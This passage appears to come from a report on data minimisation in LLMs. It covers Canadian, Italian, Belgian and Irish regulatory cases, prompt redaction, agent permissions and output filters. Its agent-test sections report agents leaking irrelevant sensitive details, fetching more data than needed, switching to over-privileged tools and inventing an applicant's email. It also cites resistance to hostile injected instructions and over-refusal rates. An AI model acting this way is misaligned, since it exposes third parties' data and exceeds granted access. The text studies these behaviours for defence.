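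Unpredictable outputs counted against OpenAI in Quebec. The company claimed that an exemption for journalistic material put its training outside the privacy law. The CAI, Quebec's privacy regulator, rejected the claim, partly because journalists use editorial judgment, while the models choose words by a statistical process with an element of randomness that OpenAI doesn't really control.

The offices also criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without measuring how accurate its answers about people were. Canada's federal rule requires only as much accuracy as the purpose needs, and the offices observed that a wedding speech needs less than an assessment of a housing application. OpenAI later tested several models without web access on questions about people, and the models were right 41 per cent of the time on average. In newer tests, GPT-5-Thinking had error rates between 0.7 and 3.7 per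 cent.

The newer tests used different questions, including requests for the biographies of notable people, so they are weak evidence about private individuals such as the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. The federal regulator considered OpenAI's progress and its promise to explain the limits of its models' accuracy sufficient.

### People whom OpenAI cannot identify

Suppose a woman with a common name, Anna Martin, discovers that ChatGPT repeats an old rumour about her. OpenAI acts on a request to correct or delete data only if it can link the data directly and uniquely to the person asking, for example by email address or phone number. The forum post that started the rumour probably contains neither, so OpenAI would tell her only whether her name appears in the training data. It would not correct the rumour or add it to a blocklist.

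OpenAI has a reason for caution, since it might otherwise disclose one person's data to someone with the same name, or block true information about somebody else. But the offices found that it had breached people's rights to have their data corrected and deleted. They noted that OpenAI would often be unable to verify that data belonged to the person asking, and OpenAI didn't tell them how often this happened.

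The federal regulator later accepted OpenAI's procedure, partly because it expected masking to leave less data to complain about. On requests for access to training data, it added that data OpenAI cannot link to one individual may not be that individual's personal data. This argument is weak for outputs. OpenAI may not know which Anna Martin the rumour concerns, but a neighbour who asks ChatGPT about her and mentions her village will know, and the people who can identify her are also those whose opinion of her matters most.

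OpenAI may refuse to remove information about someone it considers a public figure, generally someone with a Wikipedia page. It can now also block a single detail about that person, such as a false claim or a home address, while ChatGPT continues to answer other questions about them. The federal regulator considered this more targeted blocking an improvement.

### What OpenAI changed and what it promised

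The offices had first recommended much stronger measures. They wanted OpenAI to present a plan within three months for limiting its training to the personal data that research and testing had shown to be necessary. They also wanted it to stop collecting training data from sources that contain a lot of personal data, including social media and discussion forums, and to make its models unlearn data collected without consent or demonstrate that this was impossible. The first two measures would have applied data minimisation very directly to a large language model.

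OpenAI disputed the findings but negotiated. It promised the following:

- to publish and promote a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices, and to describe its training sources in more detail;
- to tell people who use ChatGPT without an account, before their first prompt, that it may train on their chats;
- to make the copies of their data that users can download easier to read;
- to keep retired training datasets apart from those it uses to develop models, and to review regularly whether it still needs them;
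- to test a safeguard that makes its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives;
- to report to the offices every quarter until it has done all of this.

None of these commitments limits which websites OpenAI scrapes. The federal regulator accepted the masking tool instead, so OpenAI can keep collecting from social media as long as it masks identifying details before training. OpenAI also keeps the unmasked pages. In minimisation terms, the regulator accepted less detail in each record instead of requiring OpenAI to collect fewer records.

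The evidence for the tool came from OpenAI. After further training on a small part of a public test set, the tool found 98 to 99 per cent of the personal details in that set and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 per cent of the harmless text. OpenAI also reported that the tool largely agreed with human reviewers on 80,000 artificial chat excerpts. Results on test sets like these can overstate how well a filter works. Two weeks before the report, OpenAI publicly released a masking filter, which may differ from the internal tool. In a harder test, the public filter missed more than half of the postal addresses. The federal regulator was probably right that masking greatly reduces the risk, but it had no independent measurement of the reduction.

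### Why four regulators reached different results

All four offices found that OpenAI had collected too much data from the web, but they disagreed about whether it had fixed the problem. "Conditionally resolved" means that a regulator found a breach and accepts that OpenAI's changes will fix it if the company keeps its promises.

| Regulator | When silence can count as consent to training on scraped data | Result |
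|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | When the developer has significantly reduced the risk to privacy | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | When the purpose was obvious and the person volunteered the data for it, or when the person had notice and a chance to refuse | Unresolved |
| Alberta | When the person volunteered the data for that purpose, or had notice and a chance to refuse | Unresolved |
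| Quebec | When people had clear information about this use at the time someone first collected their data | Conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and retention |

In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the regulators attribute these results to differences between their laws. The federal law allows for "implied consent", which the federal regulator interpreted in light of OpenAI's safeguards and what people now expect. It reasoned that the public has become familiar with chatbots since 2022 and has some idea of how companies train them. The British Columbia and Alberta statutes define when silence counts as consent, and neither definition mentions safeguards or changing expectations.

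The federal argument about expectations is somewhat circular, because the more companies scrape the web, the more people expect it and the easier it becomes to justify. The argument also does little for people who never posted anything themselves. The woman whose address appeared in a village newsletter in 2014 may now know that companies train on web pages, but that gives her no more control over the newsletter. The federal regulator acknowledged that some of the remaining data would be old or posted by others, and accepted this because it expected the amount to be small.

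The regulators of British Columbia and Alberta concluded that OpenAI had not obtained the required consent for its scraped data and could not obtain it. If they are right, masking alone cannot make this kind of training lawful in either province. Neither regulator ordered OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT, which is still available in both provinces, and both declined to rule on the newer models.

### Italy's ban and the annulled fine

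Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at the service, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to make changes, including a public information campaign. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI introduced age checks, a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training within weeks.

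On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. According to the Court of Rome's summary of the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach, identify a legal ground before training, inform people properly, check users' ages, and run the campaign ordered in 2023. Data minimisation was not among the charges, so even if the fine had survived, developers would have learned nothing from it about how much personal data they may use.

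The court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had the power to take it. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. That authority leads the case and consults the others, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its proceedings, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment.

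The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and that only continuing breaches passed to Ireland. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB wrote that the question arises "mainly" for continuing breaches. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". On her reading, any case still open when a company gains an EU establishment passes to the new lead authority, and a case remains open until an authority takes its final decision. The Garante should therefore have sent the file to Ireland. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

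The day after the ruling, the Garante had not yet seen the court's reasons or decided whether to appeal. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that this was the only final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations. The ban probably achieved more than the fine, because it forced OpenAI to change its product within weeks.

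The Garante can still act against companies without an EU establishment. On 9 July 2026 the Italian news agency Radiocor (2026), in *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI*, reported that the Garante had fined Character Technologies €158,000. The American company runs Character.AI, a service where users, including minors, chat with invented characters. The Garante found inadequate privacy notices, weak age checks and safeguards for minors, and delays in assessing the risks and appointing an EU representative. The reported grounds did not include personal data in the characters' answers.

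### Belgium's order on sensitive chats

On 17 November 2026 Belgium's data protection authority (APD) ordered the company behind an app for creating personalised chatbots to change how it trains its model. Users had complained that the company trained on their conversations without a valid legal ground. The authority distinguished ordinary conversation data from special category data, according to its publication *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*.

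The authority allowed the company to train on ordinary data under legitimate interests. It found that the company needs this data to make its chatbots' replies more coherent and relevant, that users can reasonably expect such training, and that the company had safeguards in place. For special category data, including data from which someone could infer such details, the company needs the user's explicit consent, which it didn't have. The authority reprimanded the company and gave it four months to comply or pay €1,000 a day after that for each of two breaches, one over the training and the other over what it tells users about the training. The parties had 30 days to appeal.

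The order's rule is clear, but the company will find it hard to separate sensitive conversations from the rest, because users do not label their messages and a conversation about a recipe may turn to a diagnosis. The company could ask every user for explicit consent and train only on the chats of those who agree, or it could use a filter to remove the sensitive passages. If 50,000 of a million conversations contained something sensitive and a filter caught 95 per cent of them, the model would still train on 2,500 sensitive conversations. The authority's announcement gives no tolerated error rate, and the CJEU's 2023 Meta ruling suggests that even one missed passage could matter.

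The user's consent does not cover sensitive data about somebody else, such as a colleague whose sick note the user has pasted in. The company could reduce that problem by keeping passages about other people's health out of the training data, even when the user has agreed to training. It would need a filter that can tell whose illness a message describes.

### Ireland's negotiated commitments

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads GDPR supervision of many large technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. In AI cases it has mostly obtained changes by negotiation. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train language models on the public posts of adults in the EU. Meta went ahead in May 2025 after improving its notices and objection procedure and adding measures to remove identifying details and filter outputs. In August 2024 the DPC went to the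 Irish High Court to stop X from training the chatbot Grok on EU users' public posts. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended a month later without a ruling on the law.

The latest intervention by the Data Protection Commission (DPC) concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf and may have access to the user's email and messages. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), the regulator disclosed that several companies had planned to train models on data their agents extracted from private messages. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, and the companies committed not to do it after talks with the regulator. Several companies have also committed not to train on special category data, and talks on that issue continue.

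The DPC drew attention to the people who write to an AI agent's user. If a man lets an agent read his email, the agent also reads his sister's messages to him, and she is unlikely to know that the agent exists. She has not consented and has no settings to change. Purpose limitation protects her better than consent here, because the agent may need her message to arrange a visit but the company does not.

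An agreement made before training starts is more useful than a fine afterwards, because data is hard to remove from a trained model. But other companies can learn little from this one, because the DPC did not name the companies involved or publish detailed legal reasoning that a court could test. Its statement also covers only training, which leaves open what an agent may read while it works and what it may then pass on to others.

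### Generated sexual images

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reported on 2 December that an EU ban on apps that generate nude images of real people from ordinary photographs had come into force, with fines of up to €35 million. The European Commission had also begun asking Google, Apple and Meta what part their services play in distributing these apps. The ban is too recent to have led to any fines.

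Data minimisation would be a poor tool against these apps, because an app that takes one photograph, generates one image and deletes both may use no more data than its purpose requires. The objection is to that purpose, and to an image that humiliates the person in it, so the EU did well to ban the product directly.

### Which stages the regulators examined

The regulators concentrated on training because it is easier to investigate. Whether a developer screened out children's websites is a factual question, and the answer applies to the whole model. Outputs vary between users, so a regulator that finds one bad answer has learned little about how often the model gives them. To find out, it would have to run very many tests or see the company's own results. The Canadian offices had to take OpenAI's refusal rates on trust.

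Other stages received much less attention. The Canadian offices left out the products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, although the data these products need is often easier to judge because their purposes are narrower. The Belgian order concerns the use of conversations for training, and the decisions contain little about which documents a system may retrieve while answering a question. No authority in these cases ordered a company to withdraw a model because of personal data in its weights. The Canadian recommendation on unlearning came closest, but OpenAI had already retired the models.

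None of these authorities ordered a company to keep unnecessary personal data out of its AI system's answers either. Limits on outputs, such as OpenAI's blocklist, Meta's filters and the planned safeguard for public figures' young relatives, came from the companies themselves, sometimes under pressure. noyb's complaint about the Norwegian man asks for an order about an output, but it is still pending.

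The ban on nudification apps is binding, and legislators could write it without predicting any particular image, by describing a kind of output that nobody may sell software to produce. Data minimisation is harder to turn into a ban of this kind, because the same telephone number may be necessary in one answer and excessive in another. A regulator could still order a provider to block certain kinds of data by default, such as private individuals' home addresses, and require test results showing that the block works.

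## Limiting what a system sees: prompts, documents and permissions

Regulators have mostly examined training, but a deployed system also receives personal data through prompts, fetched documents and the accounts that an agent can open. A controller can limit this data without predicting the system's outputs, because the system cannot repeat details from a session that never contained them. The sceptic's third premise, that nobody can list an output's personal data in advance, is therefore not an objection to this kind of control.

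*HEAMS* (2026), a test of memory systems for AI agents, used 729 tasks in which some stored personal details were appropriate to disclose and others were not. Agents that received none of the stored data disclosed 1.2 per cent of the details they should have withheld, but gave a helpful answer only 33.9 per cent of the time. For agents that had all the data in the prompt, the figures were 50.8 and 94.7 per cent. A memory system that supplied only the details a task seemed to need did better than either extreme, giving a helpful answer that leaked nothing in 46 per cent of tasks, compared with 33 per cent for no data and 29 per cent for all of it. Limiting data therefore works well only if the system can identify which details a task needs.

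### Removing details from a prompt

Suppose Ben Morgan, a plumber in Leeds, asks a chatbot to write to his landlord, Carol Hughes, about a broken boiler. Software on his device can find the personal details in his prompt and keep, generalise or remove each one. It replaces the two names with placeholders such as NAME1 and NAME2, removes his trade, and changes "Leeds" to "a city in England", keeping the country because tenancy law differs between England and Scotland. It then sends the altered prompt and puts the real names back when the chatbot returns the letter. The provider never receives the names, so it cannot log them or train on them.

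Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how far a prompt can shrink in this way. They took 315 real chat prompts, each with at least three kinds of personal detail, and 218 multiple-choice questions from medicine and law. For each prompt and each of nine models, they searched for the least revealing version that still worked:

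1. Test each detail separately. If the answer fails both when the detail is removed and when it is generalised, keep the detail.
2. Remove all the other details at once, or generalise those that cannot be removed, and test the answer.
3. If the answer fails, relax one detail by one step, from removed to generalised or from generalised to kept. Always test the most private remaining version next.
4. Stop at the first version that passes.

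Five details with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 possible versions, so the order of testing matters. A small model chose the order by judging which of two versions was more private. It agreed with human raters on 71 per cent of pairs, and on 89 per cent of the pairs where at least four-fifths of the raters agreed. For chat prompts, another model judged whether the answer was as good as the one to the full prompt once the real details were put back. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had to answer correctly five times in a row.

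The table gives the results for chat prompts with six of the nine models.

| Model answering the prompt | Details removed | Generalised | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 75.3% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

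On the multiple-choice questions, the search removed 98 per cent of the details for GPT-4.1 and 32.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model. These figures are weaker evidence, because the researchers kept only questions that all nine models could already answer reliably. A model may also have memorised the answers in training, in which case it would not need details such as the patient's age.

The larger models generally needed less personal data than the smallest one. How much data is necessary therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a company that runs a strong model has a weaker excuse for collecting its users' details. This finding is about the data a model needs in use, whereas the usual argument that better AI needs more data is about training.

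However, the search cannot protect Ben Morgan, because it tests a shortened chat prompt by comparing its answer with the answer to the full prompt, which the provider has already received. A practical tool has to predict what the model needs. Zhou and colleagues asked the nine models to make that prediction in one attempt. Most predictions left in more personal data than the search had, and few matched it. On the medical questions, nearly all the predictions disclosed too much. The models also tended to generalise details they could have removed, even after the instructions explained that removal protects people better. Some predictions removed more than the search had and still worked, so the search does not always find the true minimum.

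The sensible default is to remove names and numbers first and restore a detail only if the answer gets worse without it. This is supported by a test in which two other models tried to recover the hidden details from the shortened prompts. Depending on the dataset, they recovered between 2.7 and 7.7 per cent of removed details and between 5.6 and 14.9 per cent of generalised ones. Both were modest models even in 2025, and current ones might do better.

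### Closing off prompts and functions

A provider can also limit which prompts it accepts. A system with a narrow task can use a form like the pharmacy's, with fields that limit what anyone can enter. A shop's returns assistant could offer just a menu of faults and a box for the order number, so a customer has nowhere to describe the illness that made her miss the returns deadline. If her illness matters to the decision, the shop can pass her to a member of staff.

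The case for a form is strongest when the users are children, who may not understand what they are giving away. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026) cites a United States law that forbids online services to make children under 13 disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. An arithmetic tutor could go further and accept only numbers, which would make it hard for a child to tell it where she lives.

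Operators can similarly switch off file uploads, memory between sessions, or web searches for private individuals. However, a chatbot that cannot look a person up may invent an answer, as ChatGPT did about the Norwegian man. None of these measures suits a general assistant very well, because they remove functions that customers bought it for.

### Restricting which documents a system may fetch

When a workplace assistant fetches passages from a company's files, the software can check the user's access rights first and search only the files that the user could open anyway, so the model never receives the rest. If the software instead searches every file and instructs the model not to reveal some of the contents, the protection depends on the model following that instruction.

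A system that checks access rights when it searches can still disclose data to the wrong person if it keeps the results afterwards. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a customer service agent that loads one customer's account balance while helping her, then mentions the balance to the next customer. The agent was entitled to load the balance, but the operator should have kept each customer's session separate. Ordinary tests miss this fault because testers reset the agent between tasks.

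Access rights also determine only who may read a document, whereas minimisation depends on whether the task needs it. The office assistant that told six people about a colleague's hospital appointment may well have had permission to read her calendar. A calendar tool that returned only "free" or "busy" would have given the assistant all it needed to move the meeting. For the same reason, the assistant that summarised an employee's month should have received the messages in her project channels but not her private chats. If a company has left its salary folder open to all staff, an assistant will also find it much sooner than a person would.

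### What agents do when they can choose

An agent decides which sources to open, so its inputs can be as hard to predict as its outputs. In researchers' tests, agents mostly went beyond what a task needed when nothing prevented them from doing so.

In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) ran agents on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software developers. Each of the 246 tasks came with an invented conversation or document, only part of which was relevant. In one task, the agent had to approve a code change with a short comment, and its comment also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. Depending on the model, agents disclosed irrelevant sensitive details in 10 to 46 per cent of tasks. A privacy instruction reduced the range to 6 to 18 per cent. Leaks were most common in long pieces of writing, and at least one model leaked something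 in 89 of the 96 tasks that required a forum post.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are not obviously safer. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including email, calendars and WhatsApp. Every combination completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks, but the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The comparisons are more useful than the rates, because the test included only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5 per cent of tasks with one company's agent software and 43.6 per cent with another's, so an operator can reduce leaks without changing the model.

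On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the credit card details in these tasks, but 76.5 per cent of the booking details and 84.7 per cent of the personal preferences. They seem to hold back data that looks secret, whereas the legal test for data minimisation is whether the recipient needs it.

Other tests examine what agents fetch. Fetching counts as processing, so fetching data that a task does not need breaches the rule even if nobody outside sees it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks, each of which offered a way to get only the necessary data. Agents fetched more than that in 7 to 52 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For example, an agent might fetch a patient's national ID number and home address when it needed one vital sign. Agents that completed more tasks tended to fetch more unnecessary data, but agents with similar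 completion rates could differ widely. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86 per cent of tasks, but GPT-5.1 fetched too much in 21 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52 per cent.

Agents make worse choices about which data to open when the user cannot reply. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on tasks such as booking a ride from an airport, which required finding the arrival terminal. The agent could ask the user, look at a public flight page, or open the user's travel account, which also held passport details. All three sources gave the same answer. The agents opened the confidential source in 30 per cent of runs, and in 45 per cent when the user could not reply. The most cautious model's rate rose from 10 to 42 per cent, so its caution had depended on being able to ask the user.

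Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, found a similar effect when tools failed. In each of their 544 scenarios, the agent could choose between three narrow tools and three with wider powers, any of which could do the job. Six of the eleven models used a wider tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10 per cent, mostly after narrow tools had failed. It chose a wider tool 5 times at the outset, 13 times after one failure and 35 times after two.

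### Giving an agent only the access one task needs

Telling agents to be careful has a limited effect. In the airport tests, an instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the use of confidential sources by about one percentage point. Labels showing how intrusive each source was lowered it by seven points, and the two together lowered it by 15 points, but agents still used confidential sources in 15 per cent of runs. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios with each tool's powers shown to the agents. This cut the use of unnecessarily powerful tools by up to 19.3 points, but on most models it mainly delayed the switch to those tools until the narrower ones had failed.

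An operator can instead enforce the limit outside the model. For the airport ride, ordinary software gives the agent access to the public flight page and the booking service, and withdraws that access once the ride is booked. The agent has no password for the travel account, so it cannot log in even if it would choose to. The operator can also grant access to less than a whole account, such as permission to read, but not change, one field of one record.

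In one case in *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user asked an agent to tell a colleague which files were open so that the colleague could help with a fault in some login software. The agent's message also listed a draft email to the user's landlord about mould. If the agent's tool had shown it only the project's files, the message would not have listed the draft.

*Minim* (2026) applies the same idea to web pages. Its filter runs on the user's device and decides whether an agent should see each element of a page, based on how sensitive the element is and whether the task needs it. On 662 test cases, the filter passed on about 12 per cent of elements, some of them masked. By its developers' measure, this suppressed 89.9 per cent of the irrelevant sensitive content that an agent with a full view would have seen.

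Someone still has to work out what the task needs. For a repeated job such as processing returns, a person can do this once and check it. A general assistant receives a new kind of task every few minutes, so another model would probably have to set the permissions, and the prompt experiments suggest that it would allow too much. There is good reason to start with narrow permissions, because if a permission is too narrow, the task stops and the user notices, whereas nobody may ever notice one that is too wide.

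### Needs that appear midway

Narrow permissions cause problems when a task needs something nobody foresaw. Suppose a customer asks an agent to return a kettle and tells the agent the purchase date and the reason. The shop's form also requires an order number, which is in her account along with her full order history and payment details.

*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four tasks: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical form. In each, the user's summary lacked one required item, and the agent could still reach more sensitive files. The websites suggested that extra information would be helpful, but contained no hidden instructions. Across three kinds of agent software and six models, the agents disclosed about 37 per cent of the material they had no authority to share. Supplying the missing item cut disclosure by more than half.

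Cheong and colleagues distinguish what an agent is authorised to use from what it can reach. The customer had authorised the agent to use only her summary, but it could reach her whole account. Written restrictions changed what agents were authorised to use but not what they could reach. They stopped only some of the leaks and made agents fail more tasks. Removing access to everything else would leave an agent able to reach only what it is authorised to use.

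It would not supply the order number, however, and an agent without the number may make one up. In the job application, three of the models invented an email address in every run instead of looking for the real one. They leaked nothing, but they sent the employer false data about the applicant, which is an accuracy problem. An agent with narrow permissions therefore needs a rule that, when data is missing, it stops, asks the user for that one item, and leaves the field blank if no answer comes. Frequent questions would annoy people, who may start approving everything without reading it, so the agent should ask for "your order number" rather than "access to your account".

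### What these controls cannot reach

None of these measures affects what a model learned in training. If a stranger asks a chatbot where the woman from the village newsletter lives, the prompt contains no address for a tool to remove, and the chatbot can answer without any documents. The agent tests cannot detect such leaks because they use invented people, whom no model could have learned about in training.

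A model can also infer personal details that nobody supplied. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as age, income and location. GPT-4 correctly placed one user in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers make there. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers determined the correct answers by reading the posts, so the test shows that a model can infer what a careful reader would, at about a hundredth of the cost. The models are now three years old, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse at this.

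Removing names and addresses does little to prevent such inferences. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer many details, including location and age, after commercial software had anonymised the text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example with hardly anything to remove, in which the writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout and remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. These details are enough to infer that the writer is in Doha and aged roughly 28 to 33.

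This is consistent with the low recovery rates in the prompt experiments, because those attackers were trying to recover details that the prompt had originally stated. If a user never mentioned their home city, a tool that looks for stated details has nothing to protect.

People are not good at spotting the clues either. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, asked 240 Americans which personal details a model could infer from short texts, and they did only slightly better than chance. When the researchers told them which details could be inferred and asked them to rewrite the text, 28 per cent of the rewrites prevented the inference. That was better than a specialised privacy tool but worse than ChatGPT, and using ChatGPT means sending the original text to its provider. Most people rephrased the text, which worked worst, while making it vaguer worked better.

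The best protection against inference is to withhold whole passages that the task doesn't need. A filter for health terms would have missed the clues to the employee's chemotherapy, but limiting the manager's assistant to project messages would probably have excluded most of them.

Finally, users supply other people's data. A man who pastes in a colleague's sick note, for example, has little reason to protect her privacy. If software on his device replaced her name with a placeholder such as NAME1 by default, it would hide her name whether or not he cared. He would lose nothing, because a sympathetic reply would read the same once the software restored her name.

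Agents make this worse because they find third parties' data without anyone pasting it in. The companies' commitments to the Irish regulator cover only training. When Cheong and colleagues tested agents on medical forms, the agents passed on nearly all the relatives' details that the researchers were tracking, even when the website did nothing to encourage it. Some third-party data is necessary, since nobody can book a companion's flight without her name. But an agent that books it from last year's travel file may also find out that she uses a wheelchair, so it should have permission to use her name but not to read the whole file.

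## Limiting what a system says: instructions, refusals and output filters

Even after an operator has narrowed what a system receives, the system can hold personal data that it should not pass on. The model may have memorised an address in training or inferred an illness from somebody's messages. An agent may need a fact for one step of a task but should leave it out of its final message. To limit what the system says, the operator can give the model written instructions, choose a model trained to refuse certain requests, or put a filter between the model and the reader.

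### Written instructions

The operator's instructions, usually called the system prompt, are text that the software places ahead of the user's first message. An office assistant's system prompt might read: "Move meetings when asked. Never give the reason why somebody is unavailable." The model receives these sentences as tokens, in the same sequence as the user's request and any documents. No separate program enforces them. The instructions work because developers train their models to follow the operator when the operator and the user disagree.

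This training now works very well against users who try to argue a model out of its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports that Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of such attempts in automated tests. Agents also encounter hostile instructions in web pages and emails, and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of those, up from 96.23 per cent.

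These tests measure whether an assistant follows its instructions, but an assistant can follow them and still disclose too much. For example, the office assistant might be told never to give a reason, yet suggest that everyone meet the colleague at the café opposite the hospital, which hints at the reason.

The content of the instruction makes a large difference. UKP Lab, a language technology group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, built scenarios in which an agent's message must include some items and leave out others. It tested three sets of instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first was to read only the fields that the task directly required and omit content from neighbouring rows. The second was a short checklist that included whether a detail was necessary and whether it suited the recipient. The third described the recipient and the norms that applied.

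Leakage fell by 33 to 36 percentage points, so it must have been at least 33% beforehand. Usefulness rose by 16 to 23 points, which suggests that the agents had been including unnecessary information and omitting some that was needed. General advice to be careful barely changed the agents' behaviour in the airport tests. Instructions probably work better when they name the fields and the reader.

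### Training a model to refuse

To train a model to refuse requests for private information, a developer pairs examples of such requests with the answers it wants and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. The developer then usually has the model answer similar requests, uses another model to score the answers, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a model has memorised the address of the woman in the village newsletter, and a stranger asks for it. Before refusal training, the first token of the address scores 3 and the first token of a refusal scores 0. Leaving all other tokens aside, at a temperature of 1 the model starts to refuse about 5 per cent of the time. If training raises the refusal's score to 8 and leaves the address's score at 3, the model starts to refuse 99.3 per cent of the time, but it still starts to recite the address about seven times in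 a thousand. A differently worded question would produce different scores, which the developer may never have tested.

A refusal can also disclose information. From "I can't discuss her diagnosis", a reader can infer that she has one. To avoid this, a model has to give the same reply whether or not it has anything to withhold.

OpenAI now scores its models on their rate of "safe completion", meaning how often their responses and actions comply with its policies. A safe response can include the acceptable part of what the user wanted. For example, someone who wants to reach a doctor about a bill could get the surgery's number without the doctor's home number. Such a partial answer is closer to data minimisation than a flat refusal, because the model leaves out only the data the user doesn't need.

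Developers publish many refusal rates, but few concern personal data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in 2025, still had a personal data category, in which the new model scored slightly lower than an earlier one. OpenAI treated the difference as natural variation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, reports scores for nine categories of forbidden content on its hardest prompts, and its *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, reports eight, but neither has a category for personal data. OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators refusal rates for private information, but only for models it has since retired.

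Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 pools results from 16 policy areas. The company tested several models with and without the system prompt it uses on its website, claude.ai, so the results are useful evidence about instructions as well as training.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: no system prompt | With system prompt | Harmless requests refused: no system prompt | With system prompt |
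|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.99% |

For every model, the system prompt reduced harmful answers and increased needless refusals. Sonnet 5's harmful answers fell from 3.35 to 0.80 per cent, while its refusals of harmless requests more than doubled. An operator that writes strict privacy instructions should expect a similar trade-off.

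The averages hide differences between topics and languages. Anthropic attributes most of Sonnet 5's weaker result without a system prompt to questions about illegal drugs, which are unrelated to personal data. The figures also pool seven languages. With equal numbers of prompts in each, a model that handled 99.9 per cent of requests safely in six languages and 95 per cent in the seventh would also average 99.2 per cent.

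Long conversations are harder for a model to handle safely than single requests. In child safety tests without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 handled 99.95 per cent of single harmful requests safely, but behaved appropriately throughout only 88 per cent of longer conversations. The tests use different marking schemes, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Anthropic's long conversations about tracking and surveillance come closest to testing privacy. In one, Sonnet 5 drew up a scheme for sorting people into profiles but declined to apply it to social media posts. Data protection law would distinguish between the two tasks in much the same way, because the scheme involves no personal data until someone applies it.

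### Filters that look for patterns, names and meanings

An output filter can catch a disclosure that the model's instructions and training failed to prevent. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored worse than its predecessor on sexual content, and OpenAI similarly uses an additional safeguard outside the model to keep graphic material from reaching users. The EDPB expects developers to apply output filters to sensitive personal data too.

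The simplest filters look for strings in a fixed format. Some numbers include check digits, which let a filter block real account numbers with few false alarms. The last digit of a payment card number is chosen so that a certain sum over all the digits is divisible by ten, so only one in ten random 16-digit strings passes the check. International bank account numbers use a stricter check, which about one in 97 random strings passes. Telephone numbers have no check digits, so a filter can't tell one from an order number of the same length by its format. These filters also miss numbers spelled out in words, which may appear in text that a voice assistant is about to read aloud.

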